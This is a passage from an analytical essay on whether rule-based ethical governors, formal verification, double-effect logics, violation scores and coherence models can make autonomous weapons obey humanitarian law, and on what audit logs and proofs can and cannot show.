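When the operator tells the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and the robot knocks the tower over, because nobody has told it that driving into a tower destroys it. Programmers can add that fact, but they would also have to cover cases where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower might fall on it, and every new ability, such as throwing, adds more possibilities. Even if they added everything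 relevant, the robot might spend all its time working through the consequences. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to find the relevant facts without examining all the irrelevant ones. Briggs remarks that nobody would want a weapon to compute millions of ways its operators might misuse it while an enemy is attacking.

The operator can also lie. He tells the robot that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green, and the robot accepts this. The next version relies on its sensors over the operator's word, so he claims that the owner has given him the red tower, which no sensor can check. A third version rejects whatever it is told by anyone who has given it a forbidden order. This stops the liar, but it also rejects the explanation of an honest user who mixed up two towers. To tell the two apart, the robot must determine whether the operator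 knows the rule, knows that the order would break it, and wants the robot to obey anyway. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and intend *theory of mind*.

Military systems could face the same problem. An operator who enters "hospital evacuated" may have checked, may have misread a message, or may be trying to get around the governor. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or repairing a pipe. Briggs's robots are imaginary and he reports no trials, so his example shows how a correct rule can fail but not how often it would. For auditing, the log should include the source of "hospital evacuated" and any evidence for it besides the operator's word.

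In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, Fleischman goes further and argues that an ethical governor is impossible. He relies on the logician A. N. Prior's argument that a formal system for all moral reasoning would need a complete description of the relevant aspects of a situation, and he thinks combat changes too quickly for that. But soldiers never have a complete description either, so the argument seems to rule out moral reasoning by soldiers too. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, whose paper Fleischman cites for Prior's argument, also allow that people might formalise important parts of moral reasoning for a specific context. Fleischman replies that combat is too fluid to count as a specific context. That is plausible for a drone above a town, but much less so for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea.

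### A choice that no program can always get right

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a machine can fail even with clear rules and complete information. They start from the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people toward another. In their first versions, the agent fails because both choices are bad, a villain may change her mind, or the agent does not know that the switch has rusted. Their final version removes all of these problems.

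A suspected villain delivers software that will control a railway switch, along with its complete source code. She may have hidden an instruction in the software that sends a trolley toward a group of workers when a particular signal arrives. A robot must keep her in custody if any signal could have that effect and release her if none could, so the code determines which choice is right.

No program can make the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose such a program, A, existed. Someone could then use A to build another program, D. When D receives the code of any program B, it uses A to check whether B would stop if B ran on its own code. D then runs forever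 if A outputs yes and stops if A outputs no.

Now suppose D runs on its own code. If D stops, then A must have returned yes, which makes D run forever. If D runs forever, then A must have returned no, which makes D stop. Both cases are contradictory, so A cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues connect this to the railway by imagining switch software built around any program B and any input. When the software receives a signal n digits long, it runs B on that input for n steps. It sends the trolley toward the workers if B has stopped by then, and otherwise leaves the switch alone. The software always finishes quickly, but a dangerous signal exists exactly when B would eventually stop. A robot that could always judge the software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In the military version, drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect their self-driving software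 and use deadly force only if the software is malicious.

The theorem implies that any such robot will, for some software, either judge wrongly or never reach a judgement. It does not establish how often this would happen, and Englert and colleagues accept that the cases may be rare. They also make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. Most targeting rules do not raise this problem. For example, a program can use arithmetic to check whether a blast would reach a hospital.

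The theorem matters even less when there is a deadline, because it applies even to a robot with unlimited time. A drone with ten seconds to decide must act on whatever it has worked out by then, so it needs a default, such as holding fire, whether or not a program could eventually find the answer. Limits on the input also change the problem. If the switch accepts signals of at most 20 binary digits, there are about two million possible signals, and the robot can test them all. With signals of up to 100 digits there are more than 10³⁰, so the problem is still solvable in principle, but testing every signal would take far too long.

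Englert and colleagues warn that a government might excuse an unlawful attack as a "provably unavoidable exception". Almost no attack would depend on such a question, so an auditor should not accept this excuse unless the government can show that the attack did.

### How quickly the work grows

Computational complexity is the study of how much time and memory a problem requires as it gets larger. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates it with a salad bar. If 30 ingredients affect each other's taste, the sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination, and there are more than a billion. A planner with 30 possible targets has just as many combinations to consider if the harm from one strike depends on the others. For example, destroying either of two bridges might do little harm, while destroying both would cut a town off from its hospital.

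Following rules can be much faster than comparing outcomes. A program that has stored the right response to every input can look it up in a single step. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues found that judging a plan of action by rules about the acts themselves takes time that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Judging the same plans by principles of harm avoidance is "co-NP-complete", and judging them by utilitarianism, which looks for the best overall consequences, is "PSPACE-complete". No known method for either class of problem stays fast in the worst case. The law of armed conflict contains both types of task, because the ban on attacking hospitals concerns the act, while the duty to minimise civilian harm requires comparing outcomes.

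But Stenseke credits rules with speed only if the program has identified the situation correctly and the stored response is right every time that situation occurs. Briggs's soda cans and Schieman's unmarked vehicle show how hard these conditions are to meet. The program is fast because people have already done most of the difficult work, and an auditor has to check that work as well as the program.

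A program that draws conclusions from rules usually needs more time than one that looks up answers. The richer forms of deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, are generally intractable. Stenseke describes one exception, a defeasible deontic logic from Governatori and colleagues, which is fast and can distinguish an action that no rule forbids from one that a rule explicitly permits. However, it handles only simple statements and their negations. Programmers could write "do not attack building 12" but not "do not attack any building that shelters civilians", so they would need a separate statement for each building, and the auditor would have a very long list to check.

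Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but many of his results concern worst cases. A drone with two kinds of weapon and 50 release positions has only 100 options, which an ordinary computer can compare almost instantly. For larger problems, programmers can end the search early and accept a good answer instead of the best one. Arkin's program does this by stopping at the first acceptable weapon. An auditor then needs to know where the search stopped and which options the program never examined.

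### Handing hard cases to people

A program that runs out of time or cannot interpret "excessive" could refer the decision to a person. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) predicts that weighing a threat against the risks of a response will usually involve some form of human control. The ICRC blog post *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) goes much further, arguing that people must keep meaningful control over any weapon that selects and attacks human beings. Under that requirement, a person would have to decide on every attack against a human being.

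Suppose the drone checks the zone and the hospital by itself and asks an operator about the taxi. It needs a rule for when to ask, such as "ask if civilians may die", but it will not ask if it has not noticed the taxi. The drone also needs a default for when the enemy jams its radio. Holding fire is the cautious choice, but Fleischman expects pressure to let weapons fire without authorisation when they lose contact.

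The person may also depend on the machine's description of the target, and human approval adds little if the person sees only the program's conclusion. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In Fleischman's account, the ship's combat system gave the airliner a label it had recently used for a descending fighter jet, and nobody on the ship challenged the mistaken identification.

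For an auditor, the main drawback of referring a case to a person is that the decisive reasoning no longer appears in the program. The log might record that the operator approved the attack after nine seconds, but not why. The operator can give a reason afterwards, but it may not be the real one, so the log should at least record what was on the operator's screen. The auditor can also question the commander who set up the arrangement. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, hold that commanders who delegate tasks to a device must still know how reliable it is and roughly how it will behave. That would include knowing which cases the device will refer to a person and which it will decide itself.

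## What can a proof or a log show about a rule-based system?

Commanders can test a device to learn roughly how it will behave, but each test covers only one situation. A drone that held fire correctly in a thousand simulations may still get the next case wrong. If the drone's rules are explicit, engineers can also use formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property.

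*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes two main ways to verify that a system has a given property. Engineers can describe the system in logic and deduce the property from that description, or they can use a model checker, a program that works through everything the system could do. For a junction with two traffic lights, the checker would start from the initial state, follow every possible change of the lights and look for a state in which both are green. If it finds one, it reports the steps that led there. If it checks every reachable state without finding one, the two lights can never both be green in the model.

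### A drone that ranks its principles

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used a model checker on the software that makes an unmanned aircraft's high-level decisions. They assumed civilian flights only, so their ranked principles do not cover targeting, but a weapon's principles could be ranked in the same way.

The software is an *agent* with beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement that the program treats as true, though it may be wrong. Programmers write the plans for normal flight, and these plans follow the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the one it has tried isn't working, the agent requests new plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent picks the least bad plan. Unlike Arkin's governor, which blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition, this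 agent may violate a principle when every alternative is worse.

In one scenario, the drone's brakes fail on a runway. Each concern has a rank, and a higher number means a worse violation:

| Plan | What it puts at risk (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The drone (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | The drone (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | A manned aircraft (4) |

The agent compares the worst violation in each plan first, so it turns left. If two plans tie on their worst violation, it compares their other violations.

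Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which an unknown aircraft flies straight at the drone. The drone turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then produces three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk, breaks a rule about flying below 500 feet (rank 2), and risks hitting something on the ground (rank 3). The checker explored every order in which these plans might succeed or fail, allowing the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any moment.

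One of the four properties it proved is this: whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried risks hitting either something on the ground or another aircraft. With φ₃ for the ground concern and φ₄ for the aircraft concern, the property is

`□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))`

The box means "always", B means "the agent believes", and the arrow means "if ... then". Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

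An auditor should read the properties as carefully as the result. Suppose turning left has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. The landing is worse because it carries the same risk to aircraft and involves two further violations. But all four properties would still hold, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft. The properties guarantee only that each alternative's worst violation was at least as bad as that of the chosen option, not that the agent made the best choice. Dennis and colleagues say engineers can prove the stronger claim with further properties of the same kind.

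The ranks need checking too. In the written description of the brake failure, hitting a manned aircraft has rank 4, the worst. In the program printed alongside it, the same concern has rank 1 and damage to the drone has rank 4. Under the ordering the paper defines, a drone using the printed ranks would fly straight on toward the manned aircraft. This is probably a misprint, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But a model checker would not catch such a mistake in a real system. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, the verified property was that the agent obeys the policy it has, so an agent that obeyed a policy with reversed ranks would still pass.

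To find that kind of error, someone has to compare the policy with what people want, which engineers call *validation*. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which models ethical decisions with Petri nets (a type of mathematical diagram), cites one way to do this, which is to give the machine and an ethicist the same dilemma and compare their choices. Doing this with a single runway case would have exposed the reversed ranks.

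A proof of this type does well on faithfulness. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that for agents written in Gwendolen, the language that Dennis and colleagues extended, the checker examines the same code that the agent will run. The check happens before the mission, so it does not slow the agent down. The formulas are hard to read, but software could translate them into ordinary language so that people without training in logic could compare them with the requirements. Outsiders can also contest some of these results, because *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) gives the public location of the code for three verified systems, including a drone that is low on fuel. Anyone can change a rank and run the proof again.

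### A robot that predicts, chooses and records

A governor that can only reject proposals cannot initiate a rescue. If the control software never proposes warning a family to leave a building, the governor cannot issue the warning itself. Tolmeijer and colleagues make the related point that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a robot whose control software first generates some possible destinations. A simulator predicts where the robot and a nearby human would end up for each one. If every destination would let the human get too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could move into the human's path, and the simulator tests those as well. A rule-based module then picks an option, and a recorder stores the process.

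Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction and require a robot to protect humans first, then obey them, then protect itself. They chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and did not recommend them as a real code of ethics. The module compares options on human safety first and moves to the next law only if the options are about equally safe. Two options count as equally safe if both keep the human at least a set distance from danger (1.5 metres in most of the experiments), so whoever sets that distance decides when obedience starts to matter.

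The experiments took place in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with one "dangerous" object and one "safe" object. A second small robot played the human.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous object | Went to the safe object |
| The "human" ordered it to the dangerous object | Obeyed |
| The "human" walked toward danger | Stepped in to stop the "human", at some risk to itself |
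| The "human" walked toward danger and had ordered the robot there too | Stopped the "human" first, then obeyed |
| As in the third case, with an extra rule in favour of arriving early | Chose a later meeting point and waited in the "human's" path |

In each case the robot did what the rules required, but Bremner and colleagues describe only one run per situation, which they call representative of several, and give no success rates. The simulator's travel times were inaccurate, so in the third case the robot reached the second robot from the side instead of meeting it head-on. The first robot still arrived in time because it replanned about once a second. The simulator modelled humans as walking in a straight line toward an object and not knowing which objects are dangerous. These assumptions were true of the second robot, but a person in a war zone may run, hide or turn back.

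Bremner and colleagues then used a model checker on the decision module. When the module had two options to compare, the checker proved each of three properties, one for each law, in less than a minute. When the module had three options, they gave up after a week.

The reason is that the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of options. The checker had to cover about a hundred possible comparison results for each pair of options. Two options make only one pair, but three make three pairs and more than a million combinations, and five make ten pairs and more than 10²⁰ combinations.

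Bremner and colleagues made the three-option case manageable by excluding impossible inputs. The checker had been testing cases in which option A was safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. Once they assumed such circles do not occur, the proofs took between 64 and 76 hours each. In a supplement, they argue informally that the assumption follows from basic facts about distance.

Bremner and colleagues considered three options sufficient for the proof because the planner adds three. But when the robot had to rescue the "human", it chose among five options (the two objects and the three meeting points). The result may well extend to five, since the module compares options in pairs, but that would need a separate proof. The checker also examined a model that software had extracted from the robot's program, so an auditor has to trust the extraction. Bremner and colleagues recommend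 a checker that works directly on the program instead.

### What the recorder keeps

The recorder stores the robot's beliefs, the rule it used, the options and their scores, and the position data, all timestamped. This fills a gap in the convoy log, which might list only the release position that the governor accepted. In the third experiment, an auditor could see that two of the meeting points would keep the "human" safe, and that the robot chose the one that kept it further from danger.

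An earlier version of the robot combined all the considerations into a single score. Bremner and colleagues dropped this because it was harder for people to follow and harder to check with a model checker. Separate scores also let an auditor see which law decided the choice, whereas totals of 7.3 and 6.8 would show only which option won.

They also argue that outsiders should have access to such records, and note that carmakers have let only their own experts see the data from partly autonomous vehicles. An armed force could also keep outsiders from seeing its records by classifying all of them.

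### Harm as a side effect

Ranking works badly for an attack that does good and harm at once. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral philosophy, sometimes allows people to cause harm as a side effect when they may not cause it deliberately. The rule of proportionality similarly allows some civilian deaths as a side effect.

Felix Lindner, Martin Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel included the doctrine in HERA, a software library that they presented in *The HERA Approach to Morally Competent Robots* (2017). HERA uses a causal model. People list the possible actions and consequences as true-or-false variables, state what causes what, give each item a value, and state what the agent intends. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

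1. The action is good or neutral in itself.
2. The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences are good on balance.

To test condition 4, the program switches off a bad consequence and leaves the other causes unchanged. If a good consequence then disappears too, the bad one was a means to it.

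Suppose a taxi is waiting near the convoy during the attack, and that dropping the bomb has a value of 0, destroying the convoy +10 and the deaths of the people in the taxi −4. The agent intends only to destroy the convoy, which satisfies conditions 2 and 3. If the people in the taxi survived, the bomb would still destroy the convoy, so their deaths are not a means. The total is +6, and the attack is permissible.

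Now suppose the drone cannot hit the convoy, but the taxi is crossing a narrow bridge ahead of the convoy. The taxi's wreck would block the bridge and stop the convoy. Suppose also that the model has one variable for "the taxi is destroyed and its passengers die", with a value of −4. Switching that variable off lets the convoy drive on, so the deaths are part of the means and HERA forbids the attack.

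A programmer could just as easily use two variables, "the taxi is wrecked" at 0 and "the passengers die" at −4. Switching off the deaths leaves the wreck on the bridge, so the convoy still stops. If the programmer also rates the act of bombing the taxi at 0, all five conditions hold, and the program permits a deliberate attack on a civilian car, which the law forbids. If the programmer had rated the wreck at −0.1, condition 4 would have ruled out the attack.

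Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness, and it affects human reasoning too. The formal version has an advantage because an auditor can point to the exact 0 that changed the result. *Embedded ethics: some technical and ethical challenges* argues that formal models of dilemmas in general have this advantage, since they still contain subjective judgements but help people locate them.

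*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, formalises the doctrine differently, using the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with symbols for what an agent believes, intends and ought to do over time. Its conditions are similar: nothing forbids the action, the agent intends good effects and no bad ones, the bad effects are not a means, and the net good exceeds a threshold γ. A theorem prover looks for a proof that the action meets these conditions. With the values above, the attack on the convoy passes if γ is 5 and fails if γ is 7. Someone has to choose γ, which is the same problem as choosing k in a numerical rule of proportionality.

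If the prover succeeds, the auditor gets a proof to check line by line. But no program can settle every question in a logic this expressive, so the prover may run until someone stops it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord demonstrated the method on trolley problems but did not test it on a weapon.

Bringsjord's group had used the same logic in a more military setting. In their example, as Bremner and colleagues describe it, a small robot guards a prisoner of war and has to decide whether to hit back when the prisoner attacks. One module gives the robot a goal of self-defence and another covers the treatment of detainees. Bringsjord's group wanted the robot's basic architecture to detect that the two modules conflict, if possible before anyone installs them together. That would help an auditor find the conflict before the robot is used and could hurt a prisoner.

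Neither list of conditions requires a search for a less harmful weapon, so a bomb can pass even if a missile would have spared the taxi. Both depend on someone describing the agent's intentions honestly. An officer who wanted the passengers dead could leave that intention out of the model.

### A building that the weapon believes is empty

Suppose a drone may attack a building only if it believes the building is empty. Engineers write this as

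`□(B attack(b) → B empty(b))`

and a model checker proves it. The drone then flies over a house at noon. Its thermal camera detects nobody, because the family is in the cellar. The drone stores "the house is empty", attacks and kills them.

The proof is still correct, but the family needed a different property, `□(attack(b) → empty(b))`, which requires the house to actually be empty if it is attacked. No one can prove that from the program alone, because the program contains only a statement about the house, and that statement can be false. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that their agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Bremner and colleagues likewise accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but add that "we can show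 its actions are taken for the right reasons".

A proof about the drone's reasons for attacking is useful because it rules out attacks on houses the drone believes are occupied. But it does not make the drone's beliefs more accurate. If 98 percent of its "empty" entries are correct, about 20 of every 1,000 attacks on houses recorded as empty will hit occupied ones, even though the proven property holds in all 1,000.

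Some false beliefs come from the rules, and an auditor can find those by reading the program. In the runway example, the drone concludes that all is well if it has no belief that its brakes have failed. A weapon with a similar rule would conclude that a building is empty if it has no belief that someone is inside. If its camera then broke, it would treat every building as empty. A better rule would require a working sensor and a recent scan, and engineers could prove that the weapon never attacks without both. This rule would stop a weapon with a broken camera from attacking, but it would not have prevented the attack on the family in the cellar.

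Engineers can also check some assumptions during a mission. Bremner and colleagues describe a method for turning the assumptions behind a proof into a monitor that raises an alarm if events contradict them. A weapon could respond by holding fire. However, the monitor can't raise an alarm without some sign that an assumption has failed, and the drone's sensors gave no sign of the family.

Even in a laboratory, a model can differ a lot from the real system. Bremner and colleagues recount an earlier project in which researchers verified a similar robot in a simplified world of 25 squares. The probabilities of different outcomes that they calculated from this model were very different from the results of experiments with real robots.

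After the attack on the house, a log would be more useful than the proof. If it contained the thermal image, an investigator could see that the camera had recorded a hot roof and nothing below it, and could ask why the software treated this as evidence of an empty house. An entry that contained only the words "the house is empty" would be as poorly grounded as "target is identified" in the convoy log. The laboratory robot's log has both kinds of entry. An auditor could check its entries about position against data from four cameras, but "dangerous" was just a label the researchers had given an object.

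### Adding up violations over a mission

The proofs so far concern individual choices. Arkin's design also keeps a running "guilt" number, and Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a more general system of this kind. For each norm i, a function φᵢ is zero or positive if the machine satisfies the norm and negative if it violates it. The total deviation at one moment is

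`Ψ = Σ αᵢ × max(0, −φᵢ)`

where αᵢ is the weight of the norm. The machine's "mechanical guilt" is the sum over time:

`G = Σ γᵗ × Ψₜ`

Here t counts the steps since the start, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, unrelated to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's threshold. Batzorig and colleagues say that human overseers can audit this violation score directly and in real time. But if γ is 0.9, a violation at step 20 adds only 12 percent of what it would have added at the start. A drone that hit a clinic at the end of an otherwise compliant mission could therefore finish with a low score. Setting γ to 1 avoids this. An auditor would also want the separate φᵢ values, since the total does not show which norm the machine violated.

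The system also corrects actions. If the control software proposes an action u₀, a filter picks the action u that minimises

`(u − u₀)² + η × Ψ`

so it changes the proposal as little as it can while reducing the violation. How far it goes depends on η. Suppose the software proposes a speed one unit over a limit, and the norm has a weight of 1. If η is 1, the filter settles on half a unit over the limit. Only an η of 2 or more brings the speed fully within it. A partial correction may be fine for speed, but a weapon should not treat a ban on attacking hospitals this way.

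Batzorig and colleagues tested the idea only in small simulations. In the larger one, four simulated agents crossed a shared space in 200 episodes. Without the filter, agents came too close to each other in 18.7 percent of time steps. When each agent checked only its own norms, the figure fell only to 17.9 percent. Adding norms for pairs of agents reduced it to 3.1 percent, and adding one for the whole group reduced it to 2.4 percent. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4 to 91.5 percent.

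This is a useful warning for anyone auditing a group of drones. If two drones each destroyed one of the two bridges between a town and its hospital, neither drone's log would show a violation. However, the simulations are weak evidence that the method would work in a weapon. They involved no physical robots or military decisions, and Batzorig and colleagues have not yet compared their system with ethical governors or other rivals.

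They do try to account for doubtful beliefs by adding a penalty when the software is uncertain whether an action is acceptable. The penalty is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer. If a drone's software assigned a 60 percent probability to a house being empty, and therefore to an attack being acceptable, the value would be 0.4 and the drone might hold back. If it assigned 99 percent but there was a family in the cellar, the value would be 0.01 and the penalty would do almost nothing to prevent the attack.

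## How does a coherence model reach a moral judgment?

A coherence model combines facts, principles and possible actions in one network and looks for the set that fits together best. Because no ranking is fixed in advance, a principle that settles one case can be outweighed in the next. Arkin's governor, by contrast, tests a proposed attack against each rule, and the drone that Dennis and colleagues verified compares plans using a ranking that people fixed before the flight. The coherence approach began as an account of how people justify their moral beliefs.

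### From reflective equilibrium to a program

The philosopher John Rawls set out this account in 1971. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, holds that people cannot derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. They therefore have to start from their own moral judgments. Rawls started from *considered judgments*, which people make under ideal conditions and without errors. People then look for principles that fit these judgments, and adjust the principles and the judgments to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* defines a reflective equilibrium as the end point of this process.

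For example, an officer might believe that an army must never put a civilian at risk, but also that it is acceptable for her supply trucks to drive through a village, although any truck could hit someone. She keeps her view of the trucks, decides that the principle is too strict, and changes it to forbid only risks that are out of proportion to their purpose. When she applies the new principle to an old raid, in which soldiers fired across a crowded market to stop one man on a scooter, she concludes that the raid was wrong, although she had always defended it.

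Norman Daniels, another American philosopher, widened the method in 1979 by adding background theories, including empirical ones, so under his version research on how far bullets travel through market stalls could also change the officer's view of the raid.

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) points out that wide reflective equilibrium is not presented as anything like an algorithm for moral decisions. But a program needs an exact definition of what it means for beliefs to fit together, and a method for finding the best fit. Paul Thagard, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, supplied both.

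### Thagard's four kinds of coherence

Thagard first applied coherence to science. His theory in *Explanatory coherence* (1989) describes how people accept and reject hypotheses, and a program called ECHO applies it to competing theories. Guarini reports in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning* (2003) that ECHO settled on the correct theory in every historical conflict researchers modelled with it, such as Copernicus's astronomy against Ptolemy's.

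In *Ethical coherence* (1998), Thagard extended the approach to morality. He argued that moral reasoning combines four kinds of coherence. Guarini explains each of them, and all four could apply to a drone that has found an enemy convoy:

- *Explanatory coherence* is the fit between hypotheses and evidence. "These trucks are an enemy convoy" coheres with "they are driving at night without lights" because it explains it.
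- *Deductive coherence* is the fit between general principles and particular judgments. "Nobody may attack hospitals" entails "the drone may not attack this hospital", so the two support each other.
- *Deliberative coherence* is the fit between actions and goals. Bombing the convoy would help to protect a base further up the road, but might be incompatible with keeping a nearby hospital open.
- *Analogical coherence* is the fit between judgments about similar cases. If everyone agrees that an earlier strike beside a school was wrong, that counts against a strike beside a hospital.

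Thagard developed the deliberative part with the philosopher Elijah Millgram. In *Deliberative coherence* (1996), they argue that choosing the right plan often means choosing the more coherent one. In their model, an agent's basic goals have some priority, but other considerations can override them.

Thagard's example was the case of Paul Bernardo, a Canadian who tortured and murdered two young women. Canada has no death penalty, so the court sentenced him to life in prison. Some long-standing opponents of capital punishment felt that he deserved to die, which did not fit with their other views. In Thagard's network, "capital punishment is wrong" supports sparing Bernardo. The principle that preventing serious crime is good supports capital punishment, provided that capital punishment does prevent serious crime. Whether it does is mostly an empirical question, so evidence about crime rates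 can affect the moral conclusion. The goal of saving taxpayers' money also enters the network, as a deliberative consideration. One algorithm can process all these links together.

The algorithm needs a weight for each link, however, and Thagard admitted that he had no algorithm for setting the weights. He hoped that discussion would lead people to agree on a common set of constraints.

### The score

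*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) sets out the mathematics of the model. It starts from a set of elements, which may be propositions, goals or actions. Two elements have a positive constraint between them if they fit together and a negative constraint if they resist fitting together. Each constraint has a weight that represents its strength.

The program divides the elements into an accepted set A and a rejected set R. It satisfies a positive constraint by accepting both elements or rejecting both. It satisfies a negative constraint by accepting one element and rejecting the other. The total to maximise is

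`W = sum of the weights of all satisfied constraints`

Rejecting two propositions can satisfy the constraint between them. For example, doubting that a truck carries ammunition fits with doubting that it is supplying the front. Accepting only one of these propositions would create tension.

Often no division of the elements into accepted and rejected satisfies every constraint. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore aim to satisfy the constraints as far as possible, so the accepted set may contain elements that conflict.

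Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, uses an equivalent formula that is easier to calculate. It gives conflicts a negative sign, so each weight lies between −1 and +1, and counts only the links that run between the accepted and rejected sets:

`coherence = −(sum of the weights of links between accepted and rejected propositions)`

The same division scores highest under both formulas because they differ only by P, the total weight of all the positive links, which is the same for every division. W equals P, minus the weight of the positive links that the division cuts, plus the strength of the negative links that it cuts. Huntsman's coherence is the same sum without P.

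Maximizing coherence is equivalent to the *maximum-cut problem* in graph theory. That problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that the total weight of the links between the groups is as large as possible. Reversing the sign of every weight in a coherence graph turns one problem into the other. The best division separates points that strongly conflict and keeps together points that strongly support each other.

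Each link joins only two propositions, so the model can fail to represent a conflict among three. Suppose a drone's orders are to attack before noon and to attack only when the market is empty, and an observer reports that the market is full until noon. Any two of these statements can hold together, but all three cannot. Since no two of them conflict, the program has no negative link between them and could accept all three. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge this limit in a note. In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) propose a more general version that can relate three or more propositions at once.

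### The convoy without data priority

The convoy near a hospital from Arkin's simulation makes a small coherence graph. This version has four propositions:

- E: there is an enemy convoy.
- H: there is a hospital nearby.
- S: the drone should strike now.
- W: the drone should hold fire.

The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Link | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E–S | +0.5 | The mission's rules call for attacks on enemy convoys |
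| H–S | −0.8 | A strike could harm the hospital |
| S–W | −1 | The drone cannot do both |
| H–W | +0.6 | Holding fire protects the hospital |

If the program may accept or reject any of the four, the best division puts the convoy and the strike on one side, and the hospital and holding fire on the other. It separates both conflicting pairs and no supporting pair, so it scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

But two opposite conclusions get this score. The program could accept that there is a convoy and that the drone should strike, and reject that there is a hospital. Or it could accept that there is a hospital and that the drone should hold fire, and reject that there is a convoy. The formula counts the links between the two sides, regardless of which side is accepted. Each conclusion also means rejecting something the drone has observed.

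In a coherence model, someone who reversed every belief at once, and so came to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, would be exactly as coherent as before. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) call this the symmetry property in *Chapter 6 - Coherence*, part of an online textbook.

Thagard's remedy is *data priority*, the principle that propositions describing observations "have a degree of acceptability on their own". He and Verbeurgt distinguish two ways to apply it. In a *foundational* problem, the program must accept the observations, while in a *discriminating* problem it gives them extra weight but can still reject them if they fit badly with everything else.

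With the foundational version, the drone's program has to accept both E and H. That leaves four options:

| Strike now | Hold fire | Links cut | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Accept | E–S, H–S, S–W | −(0.5 − 0.8 − 1) = 1.3 |
| Accept | Reject | S–W, H–W | −(−1 + 0.6) = 0.4 |
| Accept | Accept | None | 0 |
| Reject | Reject | E–S, H–S, H–W | −(0.5 − 0.8 + 0.6) = −0.3 |

The program selects holding fire, although this leaves the link between the convoy and the strike unsatisfied. The convoy counts as a reason to attack, but the other considerations outweigh it.

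The discriminating version would give the program a bonus for each observation it accepts. If the bonus is 0.6, accepting both observations and holding fire scores 1.3 + 1.2 = 2.5. Denying the hospital and striking scores 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, so the drone holds fire. If the bonus is 0.4, the scores are 2.1 and 2.2. The program then gets its highest score by rejecting one of its two observations, and nothing in the score favours rejecting the convoy over rejecting the hospital.

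Requiring a coherence model to accept every observation has a drawback, because observations can be wrong. Blokpoel and van Rooij imagine someone who often sees the prime minister arrive at parliament by bicycle and concludes that he cycles to work. The observer then learns that he lives in another city and that a camera crew is always waiting for him. It is now more plausible that he cycles only the last stretch, for publicity. A program that had to accept "he cycles to work" as an observation could never reach that conclusion. Similarly, a drone that must accept a false detection of a convoy cannot use contrary evidence to reject it. A designer could make some observations compulsory, such as a hospital on a checked map, and leave others, such as a blurred camera image, open to doubt.

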